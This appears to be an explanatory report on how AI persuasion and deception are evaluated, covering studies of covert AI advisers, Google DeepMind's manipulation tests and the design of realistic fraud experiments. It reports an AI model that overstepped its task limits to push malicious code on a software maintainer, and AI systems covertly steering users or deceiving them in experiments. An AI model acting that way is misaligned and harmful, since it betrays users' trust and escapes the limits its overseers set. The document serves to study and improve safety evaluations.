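Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a later correction weakens AI persuasion. In their study, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could move belief substantially in both directions, so the truth gave it no consistent advantage. But a correction reversed the effect in people who had come to believe more in a conspiracy. The true arguments also considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the false ones had little influence on them, so people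 can evidently find a falsehood more plausible without passing it on.

The researchers made sure the correction arrived. Outside an experiment, someone first has to notice the deception, and a competent fraudster tries to prevent that. In the scripted call that Ho and colleagues describe, the fake chief executive says the acquisition is confidential, which keeps the clerk from talking to anyone who could correct the story.

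Persuasion also fades with time. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

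So the AI kept about a seventh of its effect after ten months. If opinions drifted back at a constant rate, the effect would have halved about every three and a half months. A single follow-up can't confirm that, and most of the loss may have come in the first few days. The difference matters to a campaign that talks to voters a month before an election. Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect, but nobody tested this in these experiments. The covert chatbot ran for eight weeks but raised its argument only when users gave it an opening.

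### When one reader is enough

These objections are strong against mass persuasion, where a campaign needs a large share of the public to engage and to stay persuaded until they vote, but fraud can succeed without either. If a fraudster's AI texted 100,000 people, 1.7% of them replied, as they did to the campaign's chatbot, and one in a hundred of those eventually sent money, there would be 17 victims. That many votes would rarely change an election, but the stolen money could cover the operation's costs many times over.

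The people who reply to a fraudster also select themselves. Fraudsters, such as those who run romance scams, spend time only on people who answer, while an experiment's average covers all its volunteers, including many who would never have answered a stranger.

Sometimes a deceiver needs to persuade only one particular person. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an incident during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. An AI model went outside the limits of its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Average engagement across the public is irrelevant to an attempt like that, because maintainers read proposed changes from strangers as part of their role.

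People also go to chatbots for advice, so getting their attention isn't a problem. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports on an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, sometimes a product that didn't exist.

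The misaligned advisers moved preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Most people still found them helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% found one kind of misaligned adviser helpful and 79% found the other helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral adviser.

This AI adviser and the chatbot in the eight-week experiment both hid their purpose, but the adviser had a large effect and the chatbot almost none, so secrecy can't explain the difference. The adviser spoke about the decision the user had asked for help with, and the user probably had no firm opinion about fitness trackers. The chatbot argued in passing against a political view the user already held. The researchers also measured the adviser's effect immediately, before anyone could read a review or ask a friend. Because they set up every consultation,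 the experiment doesn't show how often people rely on a chatbot for such choices, but it suggests that covert influence can be strong when they do.

The donation experiment addresses a different doubt, that people who move a slider on a survey haven't really changed their minds. Participants gave away money they could have kept, though it was at most a pound and the researchers had only just given it to them. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low and say that the AI's advantage may differ for larger donations or for votes. The result suggests that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot could get someone to hand over their savings.

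### Why the laboratory can err in opposite directions

In a laboratory study, participants always engage with the AI, and they are usually alert. Guaranteed engagement makes the AI seem more persuasive than it would be outside the lab. Alertness may raise or lower measured persuasion, depending on what participants do with the extra attention.

Political chatbots are more persuasive when people pay attention, because readers who take in more claims change their views more. Outside the laboratory, few people engage with a chatbot, and laboratory participants are more patient than most readers. Both differences make laboratory studies overestimate the effect, so the 13-point shift in the laboratory could correspond to 0.2 points or less among the people a campaign contacts.

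The clerk's case is nearly the opposite. Employees answer when the finance director appears to be calling, so laboratory tests overstate engagement very little. Attention makes the fraud harder, because an alert clerk is more likely to doubt the caller and ring back. If, to use invented numbers, a cloned voice gets a payment from 20% of forewarned volunteers, while 95% of real clerks take the call and 40% of those pay, the real success rate is 38%, and the laboratory figure understates it by almost half. If clerks had to call back before paying, the real rate could instead fall below 20%.

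The same model can therefore look more dangerous than it is in one test and safer than it is in another. Sorting the cases into persuasion and deception doesn't help, because a detailed false story, like persuasion, needs the target to pay attention, while a thin pretext does not.

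## What current dangerous-capability evaluations hold fixed

Developers who test AI manipulation on people mostly use typed chat with paid volunteers, who have time to read and no other tasks. They vary the subject of the conversation, the country and the AI's instructions, but rarely the target's circumstances. Such tests can show whether a new model is more persuasive than an older one, but they are much weaker evidence about how often either model would deceive the clerk.

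### Who tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind has published its method in detail. In September 2025, it announced that it was adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). xAI also assesses the risk, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the model's dangerous capabilities, alongside help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

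OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the severe risks that its framework tracks in April 2025, and left it to its usage policies and its rules for how models should behave. A company can still test a capability that its framework doesn't track, but no result then commits it to stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute has worked on large experiments, including the one with the debaters described earlier.

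Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only when these cause significant harm or are likely to. But experiments can measure only milder outcomes, such as a volunteer giving up a small bonus. The Act's voluntary code of practice requires developers who sign it to assess risks including harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk emphasizes long exchanges and people who are unaware of the influence, so a test that warns its volunteers would leave out some of the people most relevant to the code.

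### Ten thousand people and three subjects

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each country, one study was about public policy, one about investment and one about dietary supplements. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. Then they had a chance to act on their view.

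About two-thirds of participants learned about the subject by chatting with the AI for at least five exchanges. The AI had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into the riskier of two funds. For half of these people, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and false urgency ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they gave the AI only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering").

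The remaining third turned over information cards instead. The cards were also slanted, so the study measures a chatbot's uplift over static propaganda. It does not compare the chatbot with no persuasion or with a skilled human persuader.

The actions seemed real to the participants. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic group. In the investment studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

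The table shows the share of participants who responded in each way, calculated from the published counts. People "changed sides" if they started against the option being promoted and ended in favour of it. Their view "strengthened" if they already leaned towards that option and moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

| | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
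|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

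The AI changed views about policy and investment significantly more than the cards did. It was least effective on health, where the AI with non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Its effect on behaviour was smaller. It significantly increased the share of people who signed a petition, from 34% to about 40%, and the share who staked their bonus. It did not significantly increase donations, supplement purchases or requests to see an adviser.

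Even the result for staked bonuses is ambiguous. Participants staked the money on their own final strategy, and the published measure seems to count them whether or not that strategy followed the AI's advice. The AI may simply have made people more confident about investing.

The ranking of the three subjects depends heavily on the cards. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with the AI by the odds with the cards. Under explicit steering, the ratio for strengthened views was 4.76 for investment and 1.04 for health, even though the AI strengthened the views of more people in the health studies (59%) than in the investment studies (49%). The ratio is higher for investment because the investment cards strengthened far fewer people's views than the health cards did. The researchers acknowledge that the health cards imitated customer reviews, which people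 may have found more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards.

The weak result on health may have other causes. Participants found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that subject, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safety rules made the conversation stiffer.

They also conclude that results from one region may not hold in another, which is plausible, but their test doesn't show that the AI's influence varied by region. People in India differed from people in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but each comparison combined participants who had used the AI with those who had read the cards. If people in India donate more often whether they use the AI or read the cards, these comparisons would show a difference even if the AI had the same effect everywhere. A test of the AI's influence would compare the gap between the AI and card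 groups across countries.

### Manipulative tactics and success

Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts would be a much cheaper test than recruiting thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to learn whether the count could predict success, so they had a language model check every AI message in the policy studies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and pressure to conform.

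With explicit steering, 30.3% of the AI's messages contained at least one of these manipulative tactics, versus 8.8% with non-explicit steering. But the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, and none of the small differences in persuasiveness was significant.

On investment and health, however, explicit steering strengthened more people's views than non-explicit steering did, and on health it also made more people change sides. Tactics may have caused these differences, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies. The instructions also differed in that only the non-explicit version prohibited deception.

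In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, and the AI may have turned to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look counterproductive.

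The counts are also uncertain. The language model that judged the messages correctly labelled about 95% of clear examples, but only 57% of a harder set that an earlier version had flagged. On a small sample of hard cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If it mislabelled many messages, a real link between tactics and success would look weaker than it is.

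The comparison between the two sets of instructions is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random and measured the outcome in people. It gives developers good reason not to treat a low count of manipulative tactics as proof that a model is harmless. An AI that had a covert goal and was told not to deceive still persuaded 46% of the people who disagreed with it on policy to change sides.

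### From a study to a release decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to the point where one could reasonably expect severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

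Testers set an alert threshold below the critical level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and the company plans a response. The company usually adds safeguards, but it may instead raise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous. The company considers a model safe enough to release if it has reached no critical level and none of the lower levels that the framework sets for some other risks.

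Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied this process. The company recruited 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were far below the alert threshold, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

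The report's text doesn't give a number for the alert threshold, so the safety margin is hard to judge. If a deadline or a human voice raised the model's success rate by half, outsiders couldn't tell whether that would trigger the alert.

The lack of a significant difference between the two models is also weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. Even if 421 people talked to each model, the test could reliably detect only a gap of at least nine or ten percentage points in, for example, the share who signed a petition. The gap would have to be even larger for changes of side, because only people who started on the other side could switch.

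The same report shows how a more realistic test can change the assessment of a model. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges that each tested a single skill, which put it over the alert threshold. It then solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulated attacks from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was below the critical level. For manipulation, the company had no comparable test of a whole fraud, from first contact to payment.

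In its framework, Google DeepMind asks testers to make the attacker realistic by trying to give the model the extra software and computing power that people would probably use with it. It doesn't ask them to put the target in realistic conditions, such as being rushed or getting a call that seems to come from a superior.

It also recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Those defences presumably include people looking things up and asking each other. Akbulut and colleagues prevented this in their policy studies by forbidding participants to leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the civic groups didn't exist.

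This rule, like the invented drug in the 1966 nurse study, probably made the danger look greater than it would be to someone who can check. But we can learn little about the clerk from the study, because Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, and only cases in which the AI itself talks to the target. They did not assess people who use AI as a tool to produce deceptive material, such as a fraudster with a voice-cloning program.

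They describe their own study as "necessarily removed from real-world settings", and add that it involved no real harm and covers the manipulation of individuals better than the manipulation of groups. King (2026) is less consistent in the company's announcement of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, first presenting the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", then cautioning that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The caution is much better supported. King adds that the company will next study audio, video, images and AI agents.

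Gemini 3 Pro is now a year old, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a newer model. The figures above are therefore more useful for understanding the method than for judging what current models can do.

### A quiz with an unreliable partner

Factual questions allow a more direct test of deception, because researchers know when a target has accepted something false. Google DeepMind used them in 2024 in a test called Web of Lies, in which a model tried to talk volunteers into wrong answers. In other DeepMind tests at the time, a model tried to get people to click on a suspicious link or give away money.

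In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) added human competitors and prizes. Of the 1,242 people they recruited, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the researchers randomly told the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Some questions were forecasts, for which they treated the recent trend as the right answer. Human partners earned rewards for persuading people, and the most accurate quiz takers won £10.

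| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the partner to the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed the partner to the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The AI was significantly better at both, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving. Even people who took the quiz alone gave wrong answers about 30% of the time. Deception by the AI raised that rate by 15 percentage points, and deception by people raised it by 8.

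People's prior knowledge also affected the results. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without 12 questions that more than 90% of people could answer alone. The AI's success at deception rose from 46% to 50%, and the human partners' from 35% to 41%. A test filled with easy questions will therefore make a model look less deceptive.

The AI's lead over the human partners also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, as the AI's success declined and the humans' stayed level. At that rate, the lead would have been about four points on the last question. A test with a single question would have made the AI look far better than people, and a longer quiz might have found no difference.

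Liu and colleagues suggest that people trusted the AI less once it had shown itself to be unreliable. They may also have grown tired of it. The AI sent two and a half times as many messages as the human partners did, and each was more than twice as long, so its quiz takers had five to six times as much to read. The experiment can't separate distrust from fatigue. The difference matters because a fraudster could avoid distrust by telling the truth until the one important lie, but would have to write less to avoid tiring people.

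The quiz takers had good reason to be suspicious. The researchers told them that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and about half of the advice was wrong. Nine in ten people with an AI partner realised it was an AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home expects it to be right nearly always, and might follow a single wrong answer more readily than the quiz takers did.

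### The conditions compared

The table shows how each test treated the conditions discussed in earlier sections. "Not reported" means that the company's own account of the Gemini 3 Pro test leaves out that detail. Akbulut and colleagues later published the method behind the test, so the missing details probably match what they describe.

| | Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3 Pro) | Liu and colleagues |
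|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Typed chat | Chatbot | Typed chat |
| Time | At least five exchanges | Several exchanges | Ten questions in about half an hour |
| Attention | A single task | Not reported | A single task |
| Authority | Not varied | Not reported | None; an anonymous partner |
| Forewarning | Participants didn't know of the AI's covert goal | Not reported | Participants knew that the partner might be an AI and might mislead them |
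| Stakes | A small bonus | A donation or a signature | A chance to win £10 |
| Outcome | Belief, commitments and money | Belief, donations and petitions | Right or wrong answers |
| What the researchers varied | Subject, country and the AI's instructions | The model, and chatbot or cards | Human or AI partner, and right or wrong answer |

None of the three tests varied the channel, the target's attention or the persuader's authority. Forewarning differed between the tests, but so did nearly everything else, so comparing their results can't show how much forewarning matters.

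The conditions these evaluations hold fixed bias the results in different directions. Undivided attention can help or hinder the AI, as earlier sections explained. The absence of authority should make the AI look less dangerous, while prohibiting searches, which Liu and colleagues also did, should make it look more dangerous. A developer can't correct for these biases with a single safety margin, because whether an evaluation overstates or understates the danger overall depends on the kind of attack.

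### Tests without human targets

Some tests have no human target. In the simplest, researchers ask a model to persuade someone and record whether it tries. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as those used in radicalisation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request.

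This is consistent with Google DeepMind's human study, which tested whether the model's attempts worked, not whether it would make them. A developer needs both results, since a highly persuasive model that refuses harmful requests may be less useful to a criminal than a mediocre one that complies with them all.

The company's report also describes outside testers who sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This result is harder to reconcile with Kowal and colleagues' findings. The testers may have used milder prompts or a narrower definition of harm.

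Other tests use a simulated target, a second language model that plays the person. This is cheap and fast, and it lets researchers try instructions that would be unethical to test on people. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their human studies. They gave each simulated participant one of four personas, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance. They used the simulated conversations only to count manipulative tactics, not to measure persuasion.

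Because they ran the same counts on conversations with people, one can see how well the simulation worked.

| Share of AI messages with a manipulative tactic | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation reproduced the order and, roughly, the ratio. Explicit steering produced 2.9 times as many manipulative messages as non-explicit steering, compared with 3.4 times in the real conversations. But the rates were more than twice as high in the simulation as with people, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to differences in how real and simulated participants behave in conversation. So simulated targets can probably help a developer compare two versions of a model, but not estimate how often either would manipulate its users.

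Measuring belief change with simulated people would be much harder to justify. Low-resistance personas were told to accept the AI's advice readily, and high-resistance personas were told to challenge it. Researchers who counted how many personas changed their minds would largely be measuring their own instructions. Leaving resistance out of the persona wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would then rely on what it had learned in training about how people respond. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their view, so a test without people can't establish success.

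Fatigue and haste are even harder to simulate. A language model processes every word of a long message, no matter how many messages came before it. Researchers can tell it to act tired, but it will produce its own version of a tired person's behavior. To make that version accurate, they would already need to know how much fatigue changes people's decisions, which is what the test was meant to measure. The AI's lead in the quiz shrank by about a point per question, and there is no reason to expect a simulated quiz taker to reproduce that rate unless someone builds it in.

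The comparison above shows that simulated targets change the persuader's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the targets' beliefs change compared with those of real people in the same conversations. Until someone measures this difference, a developer has no basis for converting a simulated success rate into a human one.

The gap between artificial settings and real people matters more when developers also train models in those settings. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built environments from records of people persuading each other and used them to both evaluate and train models. Even small models became significantly more persuasive in those environments. Some of that skill may carry over to people, but some may only exploit quirks of the environment. Only a test with human targets can show how much of it would work on people.

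## How to choose the conditions of an evaluation

Fraudsters reach their targets in many different circumstances, so no single setting makes a deception test realistic. An evaluator can choose one harm, find out how often its targets are hurried, distracted or dealing with someone who seems to be their superior, and measure the model's success in each situation. The evaluator then has to compare those results with what a fraudster could achieve without the model. This method costs more than the usual test, and it leaves choices that a developer or a critic could abuse.

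### From the harm to the settings

For the clerk, the procedure might run as follows.

1. Name the harm and the action that would cause it. "Deceives people" is too vague to test, while "gets an accounts clerk to send more than £10,000 to a new account" has a clear outcome.
2. Describe the channel, the target, the checks the target can use and the decision point, which here is the moment when the clerk approves the transfer.
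3. Set each realism parameter from data about real targets. Where no data exist, test a range of values.
4. Run a clean baseline beside the realistic conditions, with similar people and at the same time.
5. Publish the settings, admit which ones were guesses, and name the situations to which the result doesn't apply.

Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI already have reasons to do much of this. According to its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they can support a claim of external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. The code also tells them to match the technical means of people likely to misuse the model, so a fraud test should provide a cloned voice and the firm's staff list if a fraudster would have them. That instruction covers only the attacker's tools,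 so the evaluator has to add the target's circumstances.

For the clerk, the data could come from these places:

| Parameter | Possible source | If there are no data |
|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | The phone provider's logs of codecs and lost packets | Test a clean line and a poor one |
| Time | The interval between request and transfer in payment records | Test several deadlines |
| Competing work | Observation of clerks' shifts | Give participants a normal afternoon's tasks |
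| Claimed identity | Reports of past frauds | Test a stranger and a superior |
| Warning | The firm's training calendar | Test with and without recent training |
| Prevalence | Frauds per thousand payment requests | Hide one attack among many genuine requests |
| Checks | The firm's payment rules | Test with and without a required call-back |

An evaluator who wants to estimate how many people a deepfake would fool online needs to know how long people there watch videos and what share of those videos are fake. We can learn little about real life from the values Josephs and colleagues used, because they chose them on other grounds. They limited deepfake clips to two seconds because viewers in their baseline took a median of 2.8 seconds to answer, and they rounded down to make the task moderately hard. They based the 20% share of fakes on studies of visual search, and the counting task on research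 into driving. These choices were sensible for finding out whether each condition matters.

The seven parameters in the table produce 128 combinations if each has two values. An evaluator can't test them all, so they should combine settings into a few situations that clerks face, such as a quiet morning call from a supplier or a Friday-evening call from the finance director. If results differ between two such situations, however, the evaluator can't tell which feature caused the difference.

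### An average over conditions

Once the evaluator has a success rate for each situation, the expected rate across all attacks is

S = Σ w_c p_c

where p_c is the probability of success under condition c, and w_c is the share of attacks that take place under it. The shares add up to one. Here is an example with invented rates:

| Condition | Share of attacks | Success rate | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|
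| Calm | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Hurried | 30% | 25% | 7.5 points |
| Hurried, with a claim of authority | 10% | 40% | 4 points |
| All attacks | 100% | | 17.5% |

A test under calm conditions would give a rate of 10%, and a test of the worst case would give 40%. If the developer's rule is to add safeguards when the rate reaches 20%, the model would pass on the calm test and on the average, but fail on the worst case.

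The calm test leaves out 40% of the attacks, and those produce about two-thirds of the expected successes. The case for relying on it is reasonable, since other researchers can repeat it easily, it requires no guesses about clerks' working days, and a rise in successes from one model to the next probably reflects the model.

The average is the best guide to total losses, since 10,000 attempts would lead to about 1,750 payments. Its weakness is that it depends on the weights, which are the shares of attacks assumed to happen under each condition. If 80% of attacks reached a calm clerk, 15% a hurried one and 5% a hurried one who heard a claim of authority, S would be about 14%. With shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, S would be 22%, and the model would fail. If fraudsters learned to call late on Fridays posing as the finance director, and the shares became 10%, 30% and 60%, S would rise to 32.5% with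 no change in the model or the clerks.

The main argument for using the worst case is that an attacker may be able to choose the moment. Such an attacker will have a success rate close to 40%, and if a single success would be disastrous, it makes little sense to plan for the average. But the developer would then be restricting a useful model because of a situation that accounts for a tenth of attacks. The worst case also has no natural limit, because evaluators can nearly always imagine something worse, such as a clerk with a fever.

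The developer should base the release decision on a figure that suits the type of harm. For payment fraud, S is the better basis because losses add up across many victims and banks can recover some of the money. The developer should calculate S for a range of plausible weights. For a rare and irreversible harm, such as malicious code in widely used software, the developer should use the highest rate under conditions that an attacker could arrange in practice. In both cases, publishing the separate rates lets other people apply their own weights.

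Any of these rates can understate the risk if it covers one attempt and the attacker can make several. If a fraudster needs only one payment from a firm and tries five clerks who decide independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − S)⁵. That is 62% when S is 17.5%, and 41% at the calm rate of 10%. Both figures would be lower if the clerks talked to each other.

### Success without uplift

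People in a hurry are easier to deceive, whether or not the deceiver uses AI, so the next table adds invented rates for a skilled human fraudster who faces the same clerks without AI.

| Condition | Human without AI | With AI | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2.0 |
| Hurried | 20% | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Hurried, with a claim of authority | 38% | 40% | 2 | 1.05 |
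| Weighted average | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 | 1.37 |

Haste adds 15 points to both success rates, so the uplift stays at 5 points. A hurried human caller who claims authority already succeeds so often that AI adds little, much as in the 1966 nurse study. The model therefore makes the least difference in the condition where it looks most dangerous. A developer who withheld the model because of the 40% would prevent very few of those frauds.

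Other conditions could increase uplift. If the clerk knows the finance director's voice, a voice clone may succeed where a human mimic fails. An evaluator can't tell in advance which conditions will increase uplift, so each one needs its own comparison with a human.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends three groups for any test of whether AI helps people do harm: people working without AI but with their usual tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. In a fraud test, the people without AI could use web search, scripts and their own voices. The combined group matters because a fraudster might let the AI win a clerk's trust and then take over the call. Comparing this group with the AI-only group shows whether the fraudster contributed anything.

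A deception test also needs a group of targets whom nobody tries to deceive. Some clerks will send money to the wrong account even when nobody deceives them. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people who answered alone still got about 30% of answers wrong. Without this group, an evaluator would count ordinary mistakes as successes for the deceiver. The study by Akbulut and colleagues had neither this group nor human persuaders.

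Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the success of people with AI by the success of people without it. This ratio is easy to understand and allows comparisons between very different tasks, but it suits deception poorly. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If fraudsters without AI already succeed more than 20% of the time, no AI could raise their success rate fivefold, because the rate would exceed 100%.

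When people without AI never succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI has created a new capability. That makes sense for building a weapon that a novice could never have built alone, but in a fraud test, the lack of successes could easily be due to chance. If 50 attempts without AI all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Reporting both success rates with their uncertainty, along with the difference and the ratio, avoids these problems.

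*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI, when it uses the term "uplift" at all, has used it to mean improvement from one model version to the next. A model could show great uplift in this sense and still be no better at deceiving people than a human fraudster.

The human group also has to work without AI, which is becoming difficult to ensure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. A human fraudster who secretly drafts a script with a chatbot would make the model's uplift look too small. Evaluators can record participants' screens to detect this. However, criminals use AI too, so a comparison group without it is increasingly unrealistic. A developer deciding whether to release a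 new model may care more about what it adds to the models that criminals already have. To measure that, evaluators need another group that uses an older or openly available model.

### What the comparisons cost

Suppose that human fraudsters get a payment from 30% of clerks and the AI gets one from 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 353 clerks per group. The standard approximation is

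n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

Testing whether haste increases the AI's lead requires many more clerks. It takes four groups, because the human and the AI must each face both calm and hurried clerks. The evaluator then compares the AI's lead in the two conditions, and the random errors of all four groups add to the uncertainty. If the success rates stay around 30% to 40%, detecting a 10-point change in the lead takes about 706 clerks in each group, or 2,824 in all, which is four times the total of 706 needed to detect the lead itself.

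*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same factor of four for the sample size needed to detect such interactions, in which one condition changes the effect of another. This factor assumes that the change is as large as the original lead. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) argues that it is reasonable to expect a change half as large, which makes the factor 16. In the fraud test, detecting a 5-point change in the lead would require over 11,000 clerks.

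Researchers often recruit too few people to test whether a new condition changes an effect. They find an effect between two groups, add two more groups of the same size under the new condition, and expect the larger study to work as well as the first. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the original study had 80% power, the larger one would have only 51%, even if the new condition removed the effect completely. If the condition removed only 70% of the effect, the researchers would need four times as many people in each group, so a study of 100 people would become one of 800.

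*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the number also depends on the shape of the interaction. A complete reversal is the easiest kind to detect. In the earlier invented example, where distraction reversed the ranking of a model with a thin pretext and one with a detailed case, about 80 people per group would be enough. Developers can therefore check whether a condition reverses the ranking of two models, even if they can't recruit enough people to measure small changes in the gap between them.

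Stricter standards require even larger samples. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power for safety tests, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* focuses instead on the risk of false positives in a young field, and recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims. It accepts weaker thresholds for direct replications and very large preregistered studies. The following figures apply these standards to the fraud test.

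| Power | Significance level | People per group to detect 30% against 40% | People per group to detect a 10-point interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 353 | 706 |
| 95% | 5% | 585 | 1,170 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 599 | 1,198 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 892 | 1,784 |

When money is short, evaluators informing a release decision should favour statistical power over a stricter significance level. A false alarm leads to more testing or unnecessary safeguards, while a missed danger reaches the public. A researcher who wants to establish a general fact about AI persuasion might reasonably choose the stricter significance level.

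A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence tests, in which the evaluator states beforehand how large a difference would matter and then checks whether the data rule it out. Many published tests couldn't have ruled out such a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine experiments on whether AI helps people with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, of which four have no published sample size and two had only eight or ten people per condition.

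Another problem in workplaces is that clerks who sit together may warn each other about a strange call. The evaluator can avoid this by assigning whole offices to one condition, but people in the same office tend to behave alike, so each adds less information. With 20 clerks per office and a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' responses, the evaluator would need almost twice as many clerks as if they were assigned individually.

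The evaluator can estimate the average S without detecting any interaction. With 300 people in each of the three conditions, the margin of error for S would be about 2.6 points, so the evaluator could say that the rate was probably between 15% and 20%. The evaluator could also use the same 900 people to estimate each condition's rate to within about three to six points. Developers who already test models on hundreds or thousands of volunteers could run a study of this size, and they would learn more from it than from testing 900 calm participants. To measure uplift as well, they would need at least 900 more people for the human fraudsters to try to deceive.

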